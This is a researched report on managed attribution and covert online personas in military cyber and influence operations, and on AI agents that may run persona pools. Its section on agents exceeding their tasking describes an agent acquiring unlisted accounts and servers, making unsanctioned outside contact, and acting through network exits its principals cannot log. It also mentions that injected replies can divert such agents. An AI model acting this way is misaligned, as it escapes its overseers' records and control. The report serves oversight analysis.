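# AI agents in control of covert online personas and accounts in military cyber and influence operations

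## What managed attribution is and how covert personas are built

Managed attribution is control over what an observer can infer about who is behind online activity. Militaries and intelligence services use it to read foreign websites, join closed forums, talk to strangers and publish material without revealing that a government is involved. Much of this work uses *personas*, which are false identities with their own histories, accounts and technical traces. Newsweek's 2021 investigation *Inside the Pentagon’s Secret Undercover Army* described the people who assume such identities online as the newest and fastest-growing group in the Pentagon's undercover force.

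Human operators have traditionally done this work with the help of software. An *AI agent*, meaning a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, could take over much of it. The agent would then be able to use accounts, servers and money that outsiders cannot easily trace to their owner. Whether it could use them for purposes that nobody in the organisation ordered depends first on how these identities work and who can see what is done with them.

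### Managed attribution and anonymity

Companies that sell the technology have written most of the plain definitions of managed attribution. Ntrepid's *Controlling Your Online Identity* (2022) defines it as control of the technical and behavioural indicators that make up an online identity. Some indicators, such as the visitor's operating system and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), are revealed as soon as someone visits a website. Others build up with use, such as which pages the visitor reads and whom they write to. Ntrepid concludes that true anonymity online is close to impossible. It would also be of limited use to an undercover operator, because a forum administrator who sees a visitor with no history and a masked address can tell that somebody is hiding. Managed attribution instead presents the administrator with an identity. The industry uses the term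 *misattribution* when that identity differs from the real one.

*Non-attribution* is a weaker term than *managed attribution*. Authentic8's *Best Practices for Implementing the DoD PAI Directive* uses "non-attribution" for browsing that runs apart from the organisation's own network, and "managed attribution" for blending in with the crowd. Ntrepid distinguishes *discrete* access, which gets a user past a site's basic checks, from *persistent* access, which relies on a persona whose identity stays consistent over time.

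The U.S. Army also uses the term officially. Its *Army Dir 2025-15 Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities* (2025) sorts online sources by the tier of managed attribution they require. Army intelligence personnel may consult Tier 0 sources, which the Army's Intelligence and Security Command lists. For Tier 1, a commander has to certify that the unit's mission requires it, pay for it, and comply with the training, auditing and oversight that Intelligence and Security Command specifies. These rules cover viewing and copying public material. For online human-intelligence work, which involves dealing with people, the counterpart is the U.S. Department of Defense's instruction *Human Intelligence (HUMINT) Activities in Cyberspace* (2013, amended 2019). Its text is a controlled document, so outsiders cannot read any rules it contains on false identities.

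### The cyber-persona layer

The U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-12*, the joint publication on cyberspace operations of June 2018, divides cyberspace into three layers, one of which is for online identities. The physical network layer is equipment such as computers, cables and radio links, each with a location and an owner. The logical network layer is what software creates on that equipment, such as a website that has one address although it is hosted on several servers in different places. Above these is the cyber-persona layer, which consists of "user accounts, whether human or automated, and their relationships to one another".

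A cyber-persona in this sense can be genuine or invented, so an officer's ordinary work e-mail address belongs to the cyber-persona layer as much as a made-up student does. One person can keep several personas, and several people can share one, as when the members of an organisation all write from the same address. An investigator who has worked out that a set of accounts belongs together therefore still has to find out who uses them. According to the doctrine, the hardest part of attribution is linking accounts to a named actor with enough confidence to hold that actor accountable.

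The words "human or automated" are older than today's AI agents and probably referred to scripts and service accounts, but an account operated by a language model fits the definition as written. The doctrine also warns that personas can change very quickly, which makes it difficult to act against them without tracking the changes in detail. That warning is about personas as targets, but a command with hundreds of its own personas needs to track them in the same way.

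### The parts of a working persona

A covert persona is built around a life story, which includes a name, an age, a home town, an occupation, a language and a reason to be interested in the mission's subject. Everything else about the persona has to fit that story.

Operators then set up accounts on social media, forums and messaging services, with posts, photographs and contacts. Building these up is slow, and some operators don't think it is worth the time. *Early Experiments with Personas*, a study of the Russian operation Secondary Infektion, describes how its operators tried between 2014 and 2016 to turn accounts into pseudo-personalities, with stolen profile pictures and some attempt at a backstory, before they settled on accounts that they used once and abandoned. A single-use account has little history for its operator to contradict, but it also has no friends, no reputation and no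 way into a closed group. Some operations use personas as *sockpuppets*, accounts that pose as independent people to support another account.

A persona needs an e-mail address and usually a telephone number to open accounts. According to Ntrepid, platforms ask for at least an e-mail address, and increasingly for an authentic phone number, a second address, pictures, a network of contacts and a believable pattern of daily activity. After registration, services send login codes and password resets to the address and number, so whoever controls both can usually take over the accounts.

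A browser also reveals its version, language and time zone, and it stores cookies, small files that sites use to recognise returning visitors. Operators therefore keep each persona's browsing separate. The *network exit* is where the traffic enters the public internet, so outsiders see it as the traffic's origin. It may be thousands of kilometres from the operator.

Finally, the organisation has to pay for phone contracts, web addresses, advertising and rented servers, and these payments lead back to it unless it has arranged a separate means of paying. Rented servers can host a persona's website or serve as the persona's network exit. An organisation's *persona pool* is the whole stock of personas, accounts, servers and payment means that it holds for its missions.

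The parts of a persona have to agree because investigators compare them. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) sorts the evidence into technical (who owns a web domain, which range an IP address falls in, documented financial relationships), behavioural (posting and sharing patterns, networks of contacts) and contextual (linguistic markers, political setting, who stands to benefit). Some of this evidence is public, but the rest is in the internal data of platforms and security companies, where the persona's operator cannot check how it looks. For example, a persona may claim to be a nurse in Amman. A browser clock set to Florida time, a slightly foreign turn of phrase and a habit of posting only during American office hours each have an innocent explanation, but together they are hard to explain away.

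A persona's details must be consistent with each other, but it must also share no traces with supposedly unconnected identities, because shared traces will connect them. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) describes a recent case involving websites rather than personas. She found the same web-analytics tag, a snippet of code with an identifying number, on a news site that openly named U.S. Central Command as its sponsor and on four newer sites that did not. The shared number was one of the links she used to tie the newer sites to the older network. She also found that the newer network appeared to reach its readers through paid advertising, without fake personas to promote it. Personas are therefore one instrument of online influence among several, and perhaps less favoured at the Pentagon than they were.

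### Allocation, logging and retirement

*Allocation* determines which operator may use which persona for which mission. Without it, two operators can contradict each other while using the same persona, or one mission can expose another by using the same server. Allocation relies on the *inventory*, the organisation's authoritative list of its personas and accounts.

*Logging* records what each operator did under each identity, so managed attribution can hide operators from the websites they visit while keeping them identifiable to inspectors. Authentic8's *Enhancing Operational Security with Managed Attribution* describes audit logs that link the pages visited, the data typed into forms and the files handled to a particular user. It lists oversight of tradecraft and monitoring of insider threats among the purposes of these logs. The Army's condition that Tier 1 users accept auditing also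 reflects the need for inspectors to know who the user is.

*Retirement* means ending a persona's use by closing or parking its accounts, cancelling its servers and phone numbers, and revoking its *credentials* (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to them). A persona that falls out of use without being retired keeps its history, contacts and working logins, but nobody monitors it.

### The Air Force's 2010 request for persona software

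In June 2010, a contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida asked possible suppliers for information in a notice titled "Persona Management Software". The U.S. Air Force (2010) listed six items it wanted.

| Item | Quantity | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Online persona management | 50 user licences, 10 personas per user | Identities with background, history and supporting details that are technically, culturally and geographically consistent |
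| Virtual private network | 1 | A new, randomly selected IP address each day, with the option of mixing the users' traffic with that of outsiders |
| Static IP address management | 50 | A fixed address for a persona, so that it looks like the same person over time |
| Private servers in the United States | 1 | A point from which personas appear to originate |
| Private servers overseas | 8 | The same, in the region where the customer operates |
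| Remote access to a secure environment | 1 | A clean virtual machine (a simulated computer) for every session, which the system deletes afterwards |

Fifty users with ten personas each make 500 identities at most. The changing and fixed addresses suit two kinds of access. An analyst who only watches a website is safer with a different address every day, but a forum member needs a fixed one because logging in from a new country each morning attracts attention. The suppliers were to rent the servers from commercial hosting centres around the world and set them up "anonymously". One operator was to run several personas from a single workstation "without fear of being discovered by sophisticated adversaries". The screen was to show local information for each persona's supposed location.

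The Washington Times (2011) reported that Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan from the Tampa area, had bought such software from Ntrepid for $2.7 million. The command's spokesman told the paper that the programme operated only on overseas social media sites and did not target American audiences. The Air Force asked about capacity for 500 personas, but neither the notice nor the newspaper gives the number operators created. *Persona Management Software*, a public records request by the activist Aaron Swartz (2011), asked for the winning proposal and any documents on the use of the tools. The Air Force acknowledged the request that August and promised a response by 1 September.

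If as many as 500 personas used only the nine servers, more than 50 would share each server, which is the kind of shared trace that links identities to one another. Deleting the virtual machine after each session destroys any malicious software the operator has picked up, along with any record of the session stored on it, so oversight depends entirely on logs kept elsewhere. The Air Force described in detail how to hide from outsiders, but none of the six items mentions such logs, an inventory, or the retirement of personas. A short market enquiry need not contain every requirement, and the later contract may have covered them.

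### Where an AI agent would sit

In an arrangement like that of 2010, an agent would most naturally take the operator's role. The operator acts under a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. In a military unit, this is the commander and, through the commander, the state. The principal directs the operator through a *tasking*, a recorded order that states what an operator or agent may do, to whom and for how long. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) provides an example of tasking requirements, although it covers purchased data, not personas. Before a unit collects such data, it must find its authority clearly stated in a mission directive, an execute order, an operation order or another official tasking, such as a request for support. It also needs an approved concept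 of operations that describes the mission, the authorities and the intended outcomes.

A session would then go roughly as follows. The organisation assigns a persona to the tasking and starts a clean virtual machine with that persona's browser data and network exit. The agent receives the tasking as text, along with access to the accounts. It reads the screen, decides on a step, and types or clicks, repeating this cycle perhaps hundreds of times. A log outside the virtual machine records the steps. At the end, the organisation deletes the virtual machine and returns the persona to the pool.

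How much access an agent needs depends on its job. An agent that only drafts messages for a human operator to check and send needs no credentials. One that runs the persona itself needs working logins, but a *credential broker*, a service that uses credentials on the agent's behalf, can hold these for it. An agent that adds new accounts and servers to the pool would need the most access, because it would register mailboxes, receive verification codes, rent servers and pay the bills. These authorised steps would look the same as those of an agent gathering resources for itself, so an observer would need to know the agent's tasking to distinguish the two.

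These units are adopting AI. The commander of the U.S. Army's 780th Military Intelligence Brigade (Cyber) wrote in the brigade's publication, *The BYTE* (2026), that government and the defence establishment are deploying it now. The first use the commander lists is threat detection, which requires no false identity.

### Hidden from outsiders, hidden from principals

In military cyber and influence operations, a program can be assigned to conceal its origin, open accounts under invented names and route its traffic through rented machines abroad, all of which software engineers would normally treat as a fault. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.07* (2025), an instruction on irregular warfare, describes such warfare as campaigning through "indirect, non-attributable, or asymmetric activities" and counts it as an important complement to the joint force's other work. Floyd, an Air Force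 intelligence officer, argues that planners who make good use of an "attribution advantage" gain control over the timing and tempo of operations. A commander may therefore lawfully order concealment from outsiders.

No comparable authority covers concealment from the commander, but the same tools can provide it. A network exit that hides the military from a foreign forum also hides the agent from a military network defender, if the agent has found an exit the defender does not know about. An agent with access to a persona pool could exceed its tasking in three ways.

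*Acquiring resources* means obtaining accounts, computing power, money or access that the tasking does not cover. An agent that is allowed to rent one server already has most of what it needs to rent a second. A *shadow persona* is an account or identity that an agent uses but that is on no inventory. An agent can create one without any hostile purpose, for example by losing a mailbox in the middle of a job and opening another without reporting it.

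Another is *communicating externally*. Many personas exist to contact strangers, so a message to an outsider does not by itself show that anything is wrong. *Unsanctioned contact* is communication with an outside person, service or agent that no tasking covers. From the outside it can look the same as a mission message, because it comes from the same persona, account and exit. Someone who gets a strange message from a company's account can call the company, but someone who gets one from the nurse in Amman does not know that there is anyone to call. A platform or hosting firm that notices abuse will write to the persona's own mailbox, which the agent reads.

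The remaining route is *acting unseen*, which means acting where the principals keep no records. Keeping an operation secret from outsiders does not by itself hide the agent from its principals. As long as the agent works in a virtual machine that the organisation runs, through an exit that the organisation rents, the organisation can log every step, and it may well see more of the agent's work than it ever saw of a human operator's. This changes once the agent can use a server, mailbox or exit outside those systems, because a foreign hosting company that does not know about the principal then holds the traces of what the agent does there.

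## What procurement papers and doctrine show about AI agents and personas

As of October 2026, no public document appears to show an AI agent holding the credentials for a pool of online personas in active military use. The US military has asked industry for software that might need such access, and leaked papers describe a Chinese company that claims to already run AI personas.

These documents differ in how much they prove. A *wish* is a request or proposal for something that may not exist yet. A *contract* shows that a government has committed money, but it usually doesn't show what the supplier delivered. *Fielded use* means personnel use the system.

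The lack of a document is only weak evidence that no such agent exists, because a unit that gave an agent this access would almost certainly classify the arrangement. Requests to industry also rarely specify who holds the passwords, because buyers at that stage describe what the software should achieve and leave account access to be designed later.

### What Special Operations Command has asked for

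U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which leads the military's elite units, publishes lists of technology that it would like companies to offer. In October 2022 it added a section on influencing foreign audiences, which the military calls *military information support operations* (MISO). The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* reported the addition in March 2023. SOCOM wanted deepfakes, lifelike forged videos, to spread messages "via non-traditional channels". It also wanted to take over internet-connected devices to learn which messages local people would accept. The reported passages don't mention AI agents or managing accounts. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute noted that the SOCOM document invites bids to fill future gaps in capability. The document therefore confirms that the military was exploring deepfakes, but not that it had them.

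The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) describes a 76-page list from 2024 by the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the US military's most secret missions. According to the article, JSOC wanted to generate online personas that look like unique people but do not exist. Each was to have several facial expressions, photographs good enough for a government identity document, and "selfie video" with a matching false background. The only stated use is to "gather information from public online forums".

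The selfie video matters most for an agent because it could help the agent open accounts for itself. Many services now ask applicants for one to prove that they are real, and The Intercept suggested that the generator may be intended to defeat this check. An agent with access to the generator could get past the check whether or not its tasking covered the new account.

SOCOM's 2025 list is the first of the three to include agents. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* quotes a request for "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems" (LLM stands for large language model) with specialised roles, to increase the scale of influence operations. SOCOM hoped to buy the technology on the list within five to seven years. It wanted software that would collect material from the internet, analyse the situation, reply to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments". The software would also "access profiles, networks,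 and systems" of people who try to discredit the messages, and use what it learned to influence them individually. That could mean reading public profiles, but "systems" may also mean breaking into computers. Before a campaign, other agents would simulate whole societies so that planners could test their messages.

It is unclear from the reported passages whether the agents would only draft replies or also post them from the accounts. But SOCOM complains that the information environment "moves too fast" for military personnel and wants to influence audiences in real time, which is a reason to let the agents post.

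SOCOM's spokesman told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI require "human oversight and decision-making", but he did not say at which stage. If a person has to approve every message, the system can answer no faster than that person can read. If a commander approves the campaign once, the agent could then send thousands of messages, and a person might see only a sample.

Experts who spoke to the outlet disagreed about the plan. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation argued that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, drew on experience of earlier US campaigns and said AI tends to make them "stupider, not more effective". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a problem of control, noting that researchers have shown how easily outsiders can divert an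 agent's behaviour. Agents that run personas are particularly vulnerable because they have to read what strangers write, and a hostile reply can contain instructions for them.

### The CSIS proposal and its guardrails

*Channeling Augustus*, by Yayboke, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in more detail what the agents would do. Yayboke argues that the United States pays too much attention to producing content and too little to whom it reaches and when. In his plan, agents find the influential websites and accounts in a target country, and humans check the list. Other agents collect and analyse what these sources publish, report the main points to operators and commanders, and suggest when and where to place a message. They can also write the message.

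Yayboke proposes that the United States not use the tools at home and that their content never encourage or excuse harm to civilians. He also wants agents to simulate possible outcomes in advance to reduce the risk to civilians, and humans to have "multiple points of control". The clearest such point he describes is checking the list of sources. He is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

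These rules limit a campaign's audience, content and side effects, but not which accounts an agent may use or open. Yayboke does not discuss who would hold the logins. An agent could follow every content rule while working from a shadow persona. Human control at the point of publication would stop this only if the agent had no other way to publish.

### Twenty's contracts

Former military hackers and security specialists founded Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, to help the military break into computer networks faster with AI and other technology. Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reported that the company signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million that summer. The security news site Red Hot Cyber attributes that whole sum to a contract with U.S. Cyber Command and lists a separate $240,000 research contract with the Navy. In June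 2026 the company raised another $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026). Its chief executive confirmed contracts with the military and the intelligence community but declined to give details.

The link between Twenty and personas comes from the company's job advertisement *Senior Forward Deployed Analyst*. Twenty is looking for someone near Fort Meade, where Cyber Command has its headquarters, to do "network analysis, persona development, and threat actor attribution". The analyst would use traditional methods and the company's AI-enhanced graph database, which stores people, accounts and machines and the connections between them. The job includes regular work in live cyber operations.

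"Persona development" can mean building a false identity. In intelligence work it can also mean piecing together an opponent's online identity from the accounts that person uses, which fits the term's place between network analysis and attribution. Either way, the advertisement describes a human who does the work with software. The analyst would also check that the company's systems "enhance rather than hinder operator decision-making". Twenty does not say who owns the accounts or whether software can log in to them. The contracts show that Cyber Command is paying for automation in offensive operations, but not that any of it runs personas.

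### Agents that US forces already use

The Pentagon began offering AI agents for office work in December 2025 on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, called the rollout a "tremendous success" and said staff use the tools for the mundane part of their jobs.

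Cyber units are also developing AI agents. A commander named Eubank told DefenseScoop that an Army task force of eight to ten people took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitate human workflows. The uses that Army Cyber Command describes in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* include software that sends each task to the right expert and a dashboard for network data. Neither is covert, since the users are employees on the military's own systems.

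Cyber Command has a separate programme for AI in operations. Enterprise Security Tech's *Inside Cybercom’s AI Playbook* reports that the command's budget request for 2026 included $5 million for it, out of $1.3 billion for cyber research and development. In April 2026 Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command was building infrastructure that lets operators swap one model for another, whoever made it. He gave an open-source Chinese model as an example. Swapping models would complicate any approval for persona work, because tests of how one model handles credentials reveal little about how its replacement would handle them.

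The news site ForkLog, relaying a Politico report, describes a joint effort by Cyber Command and the National Security Agency to study how the Pentagon can safely use leading AI models, possibly also on some of its most classified systems. If the military has a policy on agents and persona credentials, it may well come from an effort like this and remain secret.

### GoLaxy and the Chinese evidence

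The most specific public claim that AI personas are in use comes from internal papers of GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to the papers in April 2025 and analysed them with the political scientist Brett Benson. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes 399 pages about false identities tailored to individual targets. GoLaxy collects posts from social platforms, builds psychological profiles, and uses the Chinese language model DeepSeek to run personas that adapt during conversations. According to the papers, such personas were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

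Vanderbilt has since put the files online as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can check the interpretation. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab has also analysed them, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the files present the company's main product, the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", as a comprehensive solution. Companies tend to overstate what their products can do, especially to clients. GoLaxy denied the claims when The New York Times asked about them, but at the same time the researchers saw pages about its government relationships disappear from its website. The files also contain dossiers on at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The dossiers are evidence that the company gathered data on Americans, but not that a persona contacted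 any of them.

In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that a Chinese state research institute founded GoLaxy and that, according to the documents, the company has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the government formally controls it. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a wider pattern of for-profit firms supplying the Chinese party-state with tools and services for censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

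If GoLaxy runs the personas for its clients, it presumably holds the accounts and the logs. An officer who ordered a campaign would then know only what the company chose to report about the agents. The Record does not specify whether the software or an employee logs in to the accounts, and it mentions no step at which a person approves a message.

There is less evidence about other states. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian actors had used its tools in covert campaigns, none of them particularly successful. Brooking told The Intercept that Russia uses AI programs to automate its influence operations and that the results are not very good.

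| Item | Status | Stated human approval | Who would hold the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCOM deepfake request, 2022–23 | Wish | None reported | Not reported |
| JSOC request for invented people, 2024 | Wish | None reported | Not reported; troops would use the personas |
| SOCOM request for agents, 2025 | Wish | "Human oversight and decision-making", stage unspecified | Not reported |
| CSIS proposal | Wish | Several points of human control | Not discussed |
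| Twenty | Contract | Software supports an operator's decisions | Not disclosed |
| Agents on GenAI.mil | Fielded, for staff work | Not reported | No personas reported |
| GoLaxy personas | Fielded, by the company's own account | None reported | Presumably the company |

### Legal authority and notice to Congress

US law permits the armed forces to operate secretly online, mainly under section 394 of Title 10, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The section covers operations that the President or the Secretary of Defense has authorised and that the government does not intend to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". Each must serve one of several purposes, such as carrying out an approved military plan, defending against attacks, or supporting "information related capabilities". Congress added a parallel authority for influence work in section 1631 of the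 defence act for 2020, which appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. Lawfare describes section 1631 as an extension of the model Congress had built for cyber operations.

Both provisions treat these operations as "traditional military activity". This keeps them outside the stricter rules for covert action, the legal category for most secret intervention abroad by intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), intelligence agencies must generally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action, while the Pentagon generally notifies the armed services committees after an operation has begun.

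The Secretary of Defense has several duties to notify the congressional defence committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses:

- *Every quarter*, the Secretary must brief them on military activities in cyberspace under section 394, and on all clandestine operations in the information environment under section 1631.
- *Within 48 hours of a sensitive cyber operation*, the Secretary must notify them in writing. Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* applies this to operations intended to have a "cyber effect" on a foreign country or terrorist organisation, if they also carry certain risks, such as political retaliation or unwanted detection. A persona that only reads or posts on a forum would probably not qualify.
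- *Within 48 hours of starting a new influence plan*, or changing the scope of an old one, the Secretary must notify them under section 398. The notice has to describe the target audience, the funding, the personnel and the "tactics, techniques, and procedures". An annual report follows.

Section 398 of the U.S. Code also forbids the Pentagon to spend money on clandestine influence operations designed to affect American politics or opinion.

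None of these provisions mentions AI agents or requires a person to approve individual messages. A plan that uses agents from the start would presumably describe them among its procedures, but it need not specify who holds the passwords. It is less clear whether a unit must give new notice when it replaces its human operators with agents under an existing plan. The audience and objectives stay the same, so a commander could reasonably conclude that the scope has not changed and no notice is due.

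The reporting duties also depend on what the Pentagon knows. If an agent opens a persona without authorisation, the persona will not appear in a quarterly briefing until someone in the command discovers it. Sections 395 and 398 require the Secretary to tell Congress about unauthorised disclosures of an operation, but not about unauthorised actions within one, though other oversight rules may cover those. In December 2022 Congress ordered the Pentagon to compile an inventory of the components that conduct influence operations online, but the order covered organisations, not their individual personas.

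## What exposed persona operations show about who controlled the accounts

Exposed operations provide some evidence of who holds a persona's logins, which procurement papers rarely specify. In the American operations that researchers and journalists have uncovered, soldiers and contractors seem to have run the accounts, probably with some help from scheduling software. In a Russian operation, software created the personas, logged in to their accounts and gave each one a network exit. In a commercial service that came to light in 2025, a language model chose what the personas did next.

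No published account of these operations appears to describe a persona that acted against the wishes of the people running it. But the operators' superiors and partners did not always know everything about the accounts. Hundreds of American accounts stayed online for about three years after their campaign ended, and a Russian state broadcaster reportedly did not know that an intelligence service was using the bot network the broadcaster's staff had built.

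### The American accounts

In the summer of 2022, Twitter (now X) and Facebook's owner, Meta, removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East. They gave part of the data to Graphika, a company that maps social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. *Unheard Voice* (2022), the two groups' study of the data, covers 146 Twitter accounts, 26 Instagram accounts, and 39 profiles, 16 pages and two groups on Facebook. Some of the Twitter accounts were linked to an overt US government messaging programme, but the study focuses on the covert accounts.

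Many of the personas posed as staff of invented news outlets. In the Central Asia group, ten accounts and pages posed as media outlets. Personas who claimed to live in Europe or Central Asia appeared as the outlets' administrators and spread their articles to other groups. Some personas elsewhere in the network had faces that were probably AI-generated, and one used an altered photograph of a Puerto Rican actor. According to Facebook's data, the administrators of four pages were in France, although Meta said the network originated in the United States. The operators may have routed their traffic through France.

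The timing of the posts suggests that software published some of them. Accounts in the Afghanistan and Central Asia groups typically posted at intervals of about 15 or 30 minutes, and three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute. People posting by hand could not keep that up, so the operators probably queued their posts in a scheduling program. Such a program needs ongoing access to every account it posts from, so software may have stored some of the credentials even here, though people presumably chose what to post.

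Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory could not establish who controlled the accounts. Neither platform named an organisation or shared the technical details of its investigation. Twitter gave the United States and Great Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin". Several accounts shared articles from websites that named U.S. Central Command as their sponsor, which anyone could have done. All the groups were busiest between about noon and 6 p.m. Greenwich time. Those hours are morning and early afternoon in Florida, where Central Command has its headquarters, but also evening in Central Asia, when a local audience would be reading.

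Two years later, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) described soldiers and contractors who ran fake accounts of this kind from trailers and low buildings at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa. The contracting office that asked for persona software in 2010 was on the same base. In the Philippines campaign, which began in spring 2020, the operators posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials, almost all of them created in the summer of 2020.

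Central Command ran its own version for Muslim audiences in Central Asia and the Middle East, claiming that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. X used IP addresses and browser data to identify more than 150 fake accounts that Central Command and its contractors operated from Tampa, according to an internal company document that Reuters reviewed. Some of these accounts may also be in the 2022 data. Both soldiers and contractors used the accounts, but the reporting does not make clear how they divided the logins.

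Commanders chose this campaign, and a senior officer who took part told Reuters that the aim was to "drag China through the mud". Jonathan Braga, the general in charge of special operations in the Pacific, pressed for it. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. Their opposition might have stopped it in earlier years, when the military needed embassy approval for peacetime psychological operations, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 let commanders bypass the diplomats.

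Social media executives warned the next administration that the Pentagon was spreading false information about Covid-19. The White House banned the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but the campaign did not end until the middle of that year. The Pentagon also began an internal review. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that the campaign's effect is impossible to measure.

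### How Meliorator ran its personas

Meliorator was Russian software for creating and running fake accounts in bulk. American, Dutch and Canadian agencies described it in a joint advisory, the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (July 2024). People affiliated with RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had the software by 2022. It worked only on X, but its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

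The program had these main parts:

- *Brigadir* was the control panel, which operators reached through a remote connection. It had one tab for identities and another for actions.
- *Souls* were the false identities. An operator chose a type of persona or set a few details, and the program filled in the rest, including location, political views and biography.
- *Thoughts* were automated actions, such as liking, reposting or commenting. An operator could apply one to a single soul or to a whole group. The same tab handled new registrations and logins to existing accounts.
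- *Taras* was the machinery behind the panel. It combined the identity files with databases and automation tools, registered each soul on X and carried out the thoughts.

Taras also gave each persona a network exit that matched its supposed location. It looked in its own database first and, if it found none there, searched for an open one in the right country. When X e-mailed a verification code to a new account, the message went to a server the operators controlled, so the program could read and return the code without anyone's help at that step.

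Each soul had one of three fixed roles. Souls with full profiles, including a photograph and a short political biography, did most of the posting. Nearly empty accounts mainly liked what others had shared. A third group used data gathered from websites to look like real people, built up followers and repeated false stories from other accounts. According to the FBI, the third group looked the most genuine.

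Meliorator therefore did much of what an AI agent would do with a persona pool. It opened accounts, stored what was needed to log in to them and matched each identity to a network exit. But it carried out scenarios that people had chosen, using types of persona that people had also chosen. The FBI mentions AI-generated profile photographs and messages tailored to each type of persona, but it does not mention a model that chose its own next step. A faulty scenario could make Meliorator register too many accounts, but the program could not decide for itself that another mailbox would help it finish a job.

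Meliorator was also poor at conversation. It could answer direct messages but generally avoided them because a reply might lead to a real-time exchange. A language model can keep up such an exchange, which makes the personas more useful and gives an agent many more opportunities to contact people outside its tasking.

### Who stood behind Meliorator

The FBI linked 968 X accounts to the program. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, RT's deputy editor-in-chief organised the software's development. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a private intelligence organisation whose members included RT employees, with the Kremlin's approval and money. The officer, the deputy editor-in-chief and other members had access to the bot network.

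RT's leadership had approved the project to reach people beyond its television broadcasts. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, which draws on the FBI's affidavit, reports that the FSB's later involvement was concealed from RT. If that is right, RT's leaders knew about the personas but not whom they served. The Kremlin and the FSB officer did know, so the accounts remained under control, though one principal had taken them over without another noticing. Russia has denied any connection, and RT's press office responded with a joke.

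The investigation began with a tip from an unnamed US agency. The FBI obtained the accounts' e-mail addresses from X and found that each used one of two web domains. VOA's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X* reports that 922 accounts used one domain and 46 used the other. The person who registered the domain with 922 accounts used the name of an invented resident of Lithuania and hid his location behind a Lithuanian connection. But he also checked his e-mail without it, which revealed that he was in Moscow. A chain of recovery e-mail addresses led the FBI to the phone number of an RT employee.

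The two domains were as important for control as for detection. An FBI official quoted in CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* expected that seizing them would cut off the verification codes the accounts needed and prevent new registrations from those addresses. Whoever held the domains could also receive password resets for every account in the pool. An organisation that wants to limit an agent can therefore give it access to individual accounts but not to the mail server.

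### A language model that chose the next action

The influence service that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 left more of these decisions to AI. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a professional business that used the company's language model, Claude, as an "orchestrator" for its accounts. Claude decided when an account should comment on, like or re-share a real user's post. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*, the operation had more than 100 social media bots.

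The company found at least four campaigns, apparently for different clients in several countries. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Claude also wrote political replies in each persona's voice and native language, as well as prompts for two image generators.

The operators still ran the business. They presumably decided which clients to accept, which views to promote and how many accounts to use, and they gave the model the political outlook on which it based its choices. The model's decisions, as Anthropic describes them, concerned what existing accounts did with other people's posts. Opening an account or renting a server would be a different kind of decision, much closer to acquiring resources. The service is therefore evidence that a model can direct personas within a campaign, but not that it can build its own pool of accounts.

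Even so, the operators gave up the chance to review specific actions in advance, which Meliorator's operators had kept. A supervisor can read the instructions in a prepared scenario before anything happens. When a model reacts to each new post, the supervisor can approve its general instructions in advance but has to check the individual actions afterwards. Someone could probably do that by hand for 100 accounts if the service kept good records. A client would have had less information with which to check the accounts, as would an officer who hired GoLaxy.

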